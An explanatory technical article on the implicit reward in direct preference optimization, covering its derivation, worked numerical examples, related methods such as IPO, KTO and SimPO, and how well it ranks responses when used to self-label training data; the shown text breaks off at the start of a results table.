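# Implicit rewards in direct preference optimization and their use in self-training

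## Preference training and the self-labelling loop: the background

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023). As the subtitle suggests, a model trained with DPO can also score text. The score of a response, its implicit reward, depends on how much more probable the trained model makes that response than a frozen reference model does. Researchers have since used this score to label a model's own outputs, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process with no new human judgements.

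### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, the product of the three. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. Because these products shrink so quickly, software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The log-probability is −2.4 for the short answer and −138.6 for the long one. The calculation works for any text, whoever wrote it, because the model processes the response token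 by token and the software records the probability the model gave to each next token in the text.

In preference training, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives a simple example in which an annotator prefers an answer that adds some history and the Eiffel Tower to the bare answer "Paris". Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but most training pipelines keep only which response was chosen. Both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but a model can still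 learn from the pair if the chosen one is less wrong.

Comparisons are easier to collect than scores, but training needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

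If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the first wins with probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. DPO depends on this property. Its derivation produces a term that is impractical to compute, but the term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the rewards are subtracted.

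The model is a simplification. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift while they label, change with the framing of the question, and can form cycles when the choices are complex. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards fits all three preferences.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually begins with a model already fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

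The first is to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a separate network that outputs a score for a prompt and a response. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

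The second step trains the policy to write responses with high scores while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this setting it is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's:

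$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9\ln1.8+0.1\ln0.2\approx0.37$. If the favoured response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the move has raised the expected reward by 0.4. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is about 0.04, so the gain in reward outweighs it. At $\beta=2$ the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and a smaller move would have been better.

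The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked quality against divergence on four public datasets. On all four, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### The DPO loss

RLHF is expensive to run. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once during the reinforcement learning step, against two for DPO. DPO keeps the same regularized objective but solves it on paper, which lets the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward model in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

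$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. The implicit reward of any response $y$ is beta times the log of the policy's probability of it divided by the reference model's, which is the same as beta times a difference of log-probabilities:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

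The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with implicit rewards in place of the separate network's scores.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen response and −42 to the rejected one, and training changes the policy's log-probabilities to −38 and −45. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$, and the loss falls to 0.47.

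Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. A pair that the policy ranks incorrectly therefore has more effect than one it ranks correctly.

These pushes don't always have their intended effect, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen responses. Had the log-probabilities in the example moved to −44 and −51, both responses would have become less probable, but the gap, and so the loss, would have been the same. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert points to a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the gap widened while the chosen responses' log-probability could still drift down.

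DPO is still used, though more in open models than at the frontier. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models trained partly with it, and judges that it produces a solid model but not the best one.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Preference data is on-policy when the responses come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as other models or a much older version of the policy. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. Work on preference data uses the term more loosely. For example, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint, a version of the model saved slightly earlier in training.

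Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset, often written by other models. Repeated training on it becomes less useful for two reasons. First, once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair has almost no further effect. When the gap between the implicit rewards is 5, for example, the pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007. Second, the dataset stays fixed as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the policy comes to write text that looks nothing like the training pairs, so the loss optimizes on an irrelevant distribution. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake, the dataset has no labelled example to correct it.

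Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, measured how much the origin of the responses matters over two rounds of DPO. They labelled all the pairs with the same small preference model so that only the origin differed. They scored models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of comparisons a model wins against a baseline, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. A first round on off-policy pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.6% to 27.7%. A second round added 0.1 points when it used off-policy pairs and 12.8 points when it used the model's own responses.

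A weak model can gain more at first from off-policy pairs than from its own samples. Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, a weaker starting model, gained 12.7 points from a first round on off-policy pairs and 5.6 from a first round on its own samples. In the second round, its own samples worked much better. Phi-2, which is weaker still, got slightly worse when it trained on its own samples from the start. Their explanation is that a weak model seldom produces a response good enough to prefer, so it first needs varied examples from outside. If they are right, a self-training loop should begin from a model that has already learned from outside preference data.

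Other comparisons also favour training on a model's own outputs. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on a different model's responses. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The same pipeline produced much larger gains with EuroLLM's own responses.

The result most relevant to self-training comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared offline training on a fixed set of responses with online training on responses sampled from the current policy. Both used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. A preference model labelled the online samples, but it had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so online training had no extra human judgements. It still gave better results at the same divergence from the starting model. Broader coverage and higher-quality responses did not convincingly explain the gap, but moving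 the fixed dataset closer to the starting policy's own outputs did help. So fresh samples can be useful even when their labels add no new human judgements, and self-labelling would have little to offer if they were not.

### The loop, its appeal and the worry

New responses must be labelled before they can be used for preference training. Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, uses a separate reward model to label them. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the policy's own implicit reward instead. They start with a model that has been through one round of DPO on existing preference data. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and they score each response with the model's implicit reward. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They then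 run DPO on these new pairs, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round.

Self-labelling is appealing mostly because it saves money and time. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than one cent. A typical contract for human labels runs about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches, and the model keeps changing while they wait. An AI judge removes most of the delay, but someone still has to choose it, run it and pay for it in every round. Computing the implicit reward requires only the policy and its reference model, which a DPO run already has in memory.

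The concern with self-labelling is that the model scores its own responses. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise partly averages out over thousands of pairs, but bias does not. Language models that act as judges are known to prefer their own responses to those of other models. That bias has less effect here because every candidate comes from the same policy, but the weights that produced a mistake still help to score it, and the loop has no outside signal to correct the score. If the implicit reward favours long answers, the chosen responses will be longer than the rejected ones, the next policy will write longer answers, and that policy will then score the responses in the following round. Chen and colleagues accept that the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy for human preferences,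 and they mix some of the original preference pairs back into every round.

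## Computing the implicit reward from two models

The formula for the implicit reward follows from the RLHF objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* finds the policy that best balances reward against divergence from the reference model, then rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### Solving for the optimal policy

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation:

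$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and the two log-probabilities combine into a log-ratio:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

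$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not generally sum to one. Dividing by their sum, known as the partition function, gives a distribution:

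$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The partition function depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and beta, but not on $\pi$, so the policy affects only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one.

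### Recovering the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Computing the log-ratio requires only two language models. The other term is infeasible to compute because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token responses.

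This is the term that cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole lists.

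DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and trains it until the differences fit the preference labels. At the exact optimum, $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals the true reward minus a constant, but for a policy from a real training run it is an estimate whose quality depends on the data and the fit.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and beta is 0.1. For each response, the table shows the true reward, the probability under the optimal policy, and the implicit reward computed from that policy.

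| Response | Reference probability | True reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Optimal policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.417 | −0.182 | −0.0182 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0693 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.0511 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.083 | −0.875 | −0.0875 |

The products sum to 1.2, which is $Z$, and dividing each product by 1.2 gives the optimal policy. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ then gives implicit rewards that are all 0.0182 below the true rewards. This shift equals $-\beta\log Z=-0.1\times\ln1.2=-0.0182$. Because it is the same for every reward, B is still 0.0693 above A, and A is still 0.0693 above C.

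The offset $\beta\log Z$ is also the maximum value of the objective. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.02888 and a KL penalty of 0.01065, so the objective equals 0.02888 − 0.01065 = 0.01823.

The rewards in this example differ by only 0.0693. Under Bradley–Terry, this gap means that people prefer B to A 51.7% of the time, yet the optimal policy doubles the probability of B relative to A. In general, if people prefer one response to another with probability $p$, the optimal policy multiplies its relative probability by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a 60% preference gives a factor of about 58.

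### The computation in practice

Scoring a response takes one forward pass through each model and no sampling:

1. Join the prompt and the response in the format used for training, and run the policy over the text. At each position, record the log-probability of the token that actually comes next.
2. Add up these values over the response tokens, including the token that ends the response. Leave out the prompt tokens.
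3. Do the same with the reference model on exactly the same tokens.
4. Subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's sum and multiply by beta.

Suppose the policy assigns the tokens of a four-token response log-probabilities of −0.2, −1.1, −0.4 and −0.1, and the reference model assigns them −0.3, −1.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The sums are −1.8 and −2.8. Their difference is 1.0, so the implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.1.

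The code in the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* returns these scores alongside the loss. The default beta is 0.1, and the summarization experiments use 0.5. The score is a sum of one term per token, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret these terms as token-level rewards in *From r to Q*.

Sampling software often reports log-probabilities after applying a temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. These values come from a different distribution than the model's original one, so it is safer to score the finished text again with both models. Rounding can also distort the score, because it is a small difference between two large sums. In 16-bit bfloat16, neighbouring values with magnitudes between 128 and 256 are a whole unit apart, so a sum of −138.6 would round to −139. Accumulating the sums in 32-bit precision avoids this.

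### What the score does not determine

Preferences depend only on reward differences, so they cannot reveal the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the worked example, true rewards of 1, 1.0693 and 0.9307 would lead to the same three policy probabilities and implicit rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity remains at any sample size.

*Direct Preference Optimization* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It proves that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that has the form of a log-ratio times beta. That member satisfies

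$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)=1$$

Normalization sets the zero point of the implicit reward for each prompt, regardless of response quality. A score of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.02 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. A prompt's average score does not measure quality either, because the expected implicit reward over the policy's own responses equals beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. A high average shows that training moved the policy far from the reference model on that prompt, which may have made its responses better or worse.

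For self-labelling, this means choosing the best and worst responses separately for each prompt. A filter that keeps every response scoring above 0.5 would favour some prompts for reasons unrelated to response quality. The missing offset also matters when judging whether a response is acceptable at all. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proves that two rewards can predict the same preferences and still imply different judgements against a fixed standard.

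The scale of the implicit reward depends on $\beta$, which isn't stored in the model weights, so whoever computes the reward has to supply the value used in training. A wrong value multiplies all rewards by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged but changes the implied preference probabilities. For example, a log-ratio gap of 5 corresponds to a 62% preference at $\beta=0.1$ and a 92% preference at $\beta=0.5$. The right $\beta$ is therefore necessary for computing soft labels, which give the probability that a response wins, but not for picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

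The scale of a reward also affects optimization. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by $c$ at a fixed beta has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by $c$, so two rewards can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

Take any policy $\pi$, trained or untrained, that gives every response some probability. Compute its implicit reward against a reference model, then ask which policy would be optimal for that reward with the same reference model and the same beta. The formula for the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$:

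$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi(y\mid x)$$

These values already sum to one, so $Z(x)=1$ and the optimum is $\pi$ itself. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) state this result for the same score in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, where they use the score to train models on comparisons from automatic tests.

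The identity also holds for bad policies. Suppose a faulty training run had produced probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for A, B and C in the worked example. The implicit rewards would be −0.161, −0.110 and 0.139. C, the worst response, would have the highest implicit reward, and the faulty policy would be exactly optimal for these rewards.

The implicit reward therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the policy. Any accurate information it contains about quality came from the preference data or the model's earlier training. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with the same reference model and beta, would not improve the policy. Self-training changes the policy only because it changes the optimization problem, for instance by replacing the reference model or turning a small score difference into a hard label. Whether this improves the policy depends on how often the scores rank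 new responses correctly.

### Full support and Bradley–Terry preferences

The derivation requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. If a response has zero probability, its log-ratio is undefined and no reward could make the policy produce it. Language models formally meet this requirement because their output layer gives every token a positive probability.

Very small probabilities are still a problem, because the formula assigns scores to responses that the training data is unlikely to contain. For example, a reference model might write a response once in a million attempts, while people prefer it to any other response 80% of the time and consider all the others equally good. An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1, so at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing this response by $4^{10}$, or about a million, and would write it about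 half the time. But a preference dataset sampled from the reference model would almost certainly not contain the response, so its score would depend entirely on how the network generalizes from other responses.

The assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model is stronger, and cyclic preferences violate it. If each response in a cycle of three beats the next 70% of the time, and the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

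If everyone prefers response B to response A, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy never writes A, whatever the value of beta. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so most pairs look unanimous. For any one such pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, and only early stopping or the influence of other pairs limits the gap. Its size may therefore depend more on how long the model was trained than on how strongly anyone preferred one response.

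### When the policy cannot express the optimum

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real policy is a network with a fixed number of weights, so it cannot set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what DPO does under this limit. Each setting of the weights defines one implicit reward function, and the true reward is usually not among them. DPO then picks the available function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it, so the learned reward depends on which comparisons were collected.

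One constructed example has three responses and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The true rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$ for A, $e^{-\theta}$ for B and 1 for C. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are then $\beta\theta$ for A, $-\beta\theta$ for B and 0 for C. They rank the responses A, C, B when $\theta$ is positive and B, C, A when it is negative, so no value of $\theta$ gives the true order of B, A, C.

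When comparisons between A and C dominate the dataset, DPO makes $\beta\theta$ close to 1 to match the probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ that A beats C. This also makes B the least likely of the three. With $\beta=1$, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average true reward falls from 2.00 under the reference model to 1.85. The implicit reward ranks A above B, although people prefer B.

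Other datasets give a different answer with the same responses and preferences:

| Dataset or method, at $\beta=1$ | $\theta$ | Top-ranked response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | none | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 1.0 | A | 1.85 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and B | −0.5 | B | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | about −1.0 | B | 2.42 |

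B also ranks first when all three comparisons are equally common. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins when comparisons of A with C are about 3.65 times as common as comparisons of each other pair. The example assumes no label noise, unlimited data, exact optimization and a reference model that covers all three responses evenly, so cleaner labels or a longer run would not correct the reversal. A self-labelling step that used this reward would mark A as chosen over B and train the next policy on that mistake.

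Even the policy from reinforcement learning has a faulty implicit reward, which correctly ranks B first but places C above A. When expressiveness is limited, the best available policy does not necessarily score all responses well.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response and penalizes offsets that would change the solution reinforcement learning reaches. In the example, an offset could raise A and B equally relative to C, which the single parameter cannot do. Because the offsets exist only for training responses, they cannot be used to score new ones, so any benefit to self-labelling has to come through a better policy.

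A model with billions of weights is far more flexible than the three-response policy, but experiments give some evidence that the problem still matters. Gopalan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested how often they gave the chosen response a higher likelihood on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Relative to the untrained model, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it fell 8% with DPO and rose 18% with AuxDPO. The extra offsets could help for other reasons, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs. But AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if limited expressiveness were the cause. The risk is therefore probably greater in self-training loops that use small adapters to save memory.

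### The rewards implied by IPO, KTO and SimPO

Other direct alignment algorithms also leave behind a model that can score text, but the scores do not all mean the same thing.

| Method | Score of a response | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Beta times the log-ratio | Bradley–Terry reward, up to a prompt-only offset |
| IPO | Beta times the log-ratio | Probability of beating a typical response, up to a prompt-only offset |
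| KTO | The log-ratio, with beta applied in the loss | Desirability relative to a shared baseline |
| SimPO | Beta times the average log-probability per token | How predictable the response is to the policy |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses the problem of unanimous preferences by replacing the reward in the objective with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a comparison policy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution, which has the same form as before but with this win probability in place of $r$. Beta times the log-ratio therefore estimates a win probability plus a constant. At the optimum, two such scores can differ by at most 1, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards can differ by any amount. Raising the win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to an IPO score, but 2.4 on the log-odds scale that DPO uses.

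In practice, IPO trains on preference pairs with a squared loss:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Suppose two responses are equally common and one always beats the other. Against a random draw from the two, the winner has a win probability of 0.75, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the loser has 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is $0.5/\beta$, or 5 at $\beta=0.1$. Pushing the gap past the target raises the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the IPO loss does not need the Bradley–Terry model and that IPO avoided overfitting in a synthetic experiment where DPO did not. However, IPO did worse than DPO in tests reported in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia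 and Chen, 2024), where a Mistral-7B base model reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% with IPO and 15.1% with DPO.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, learns from single responses that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. It keeps the log-ratio but has no second response to subtract. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues compare each log-ratio with a baseline $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With equal weights on both kinds of label, the loss for a desirable response is

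$$1-\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right)\right)$$

and the sign inside the logistic function flips for an undesirable one. Sampling from the policy to estimate $z_0$ would be slow, so they match prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts and average the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. All examples in the batch share this estimate. The baseline does affect the result: removing it cost 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A shared baseline gives zero more meaning than it has in DPO, but it is a rough and deliberately biased estimate, so comparing KTO scores across prompts remains risky.

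With DPO, IPO and KTO, the response with the highest score may not be the one the policy is most likely to write. The log-ratio measures a change in probability, and a response's probability can rise a lot and still be low. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an optimal DPO policy can give a higher probability to a response that most people reject, even though its implicit reward ranks the majority's choice higher. With a 60% majority and $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the reference model makes the minority's choice more than 58 times as probable. For two responses of 200 tokens, that is an average difference of just over 0.02 in log-probability per token. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives a similar condition for IPO, where a perfect fit leaves the rejected response more probable if its log-probability under the reference model was higher by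 more than $1/(2\beta)$.

The mismatch is common. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found that the ranking by implicit reward agreed with the ranking by average log-probability on only about half of the training pairs. They regard this as a defect, since generation uses the policy alone. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and defines the reward as

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

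where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss also requires the chosen response to win by a margin. Beta is much larger here, typically 2.0 to 2.5, and has no KL penalty behind it, so values from DPO do not carry over. Dividing by length is essential. Without it, Meng and colleagues found that the model drifted toward longer and worse responses.

The implicit reward and the SimPO score can rank the same pair of responses differently. In the earlier DPO loss example, the policy's log-probabilities were −38 for the chosen response and −45 for the rejected one, and the chosen response had the higher implicit reward. If the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one 30, the average log-probabilities per token are −1.9 and −1.5. With $\beta=2$, the SimPO scores are −3.8 and −3.0, so the rejected response scores higher.

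Meng and colleagues report that training with SimPO improves on DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but this doesn't establish that SimPO's reward is good for labeling new responses. Before any preference training, the DPO score is zero for every response, so later scores reflect only the change in the policy. The SimPO score already ranks responses at that point, by how predictable they are to the model. Computing it doesn't require a forward pass through the reference model, but the score mixes the effects of preference training with tendencies the model already had.

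## Testing how well the implicit reward ranks responses

Measuring how well the implicit reward ranks new responses requires preference labels from outside the self-training loop, because the reward's derivation does not show this. The result depends heavily on which responses the test compares.

### Ranking accuracy and the choice of test pairs

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which a reward scores the chosen response higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a correct answer:

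$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})>r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})=r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. For the implicit reward, comparing the two log-ratios is enough.

Before DPO training, the implicit reward is tied on every pair, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. *AgenticGen* (2026), which trains a model to plan video advertisements, uses a more informative baseline, the starting model's log-likelihood. The chosen response in each pair is the one whose advertisement did better commercially. The baseline ranked 49.7% of pairs correctly on strategy selection and 50.6% on draft writing. After DPO, the implicit reward ranked 56.5% and 58.3% correctly.

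Low figures like these may reflect noisy labels as well as a poor reward. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy on some older preference test sets cannot exceed 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. Small test sets add sampling error. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1.1 with 2,000.

Four kinds of test pairs are useful for judging an implicit reward:

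| Test pairs | What differs from the training pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | Only the individual prompts and responses | The test split of UltraFeedback |
| Pairs with shifted prompts | The topic or task | Training on summaries of Reddit posts, testing on summaries of news articles |
| Pairs with reworded responses | The wording, while the meaning stays the same | Paraphrases or translations of the test split |
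| Pairs of the policy's own outputs | The model that wrote the responses, which changes every round | Several samples from the current policy for each prompt |

A self-training loop labels only the policy's own outputs, so the reward's accuracy on those outputs matters most. They can also be harder to rank than benchmark responses. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that many benchmarks take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward can score well by recognizing the strong model's style. Recognizing style in this way doesn't help to rank two samples from the same policy. The policy also changes from round to round, so a reward that was accurate in the first round may be less accurate in the third. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trains creative-writing policies with AI judges, accordingly distinguishes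 agreement on fixed pairs of human-written stories from agreement on pairs from a changing policy.

### Public DPO models on RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 public models, including chat models trained with DPO. Their benchmark has four sections covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and a fifth that collects test sets from older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and OpenAI's summarization comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in percent.

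| Model | Reward | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
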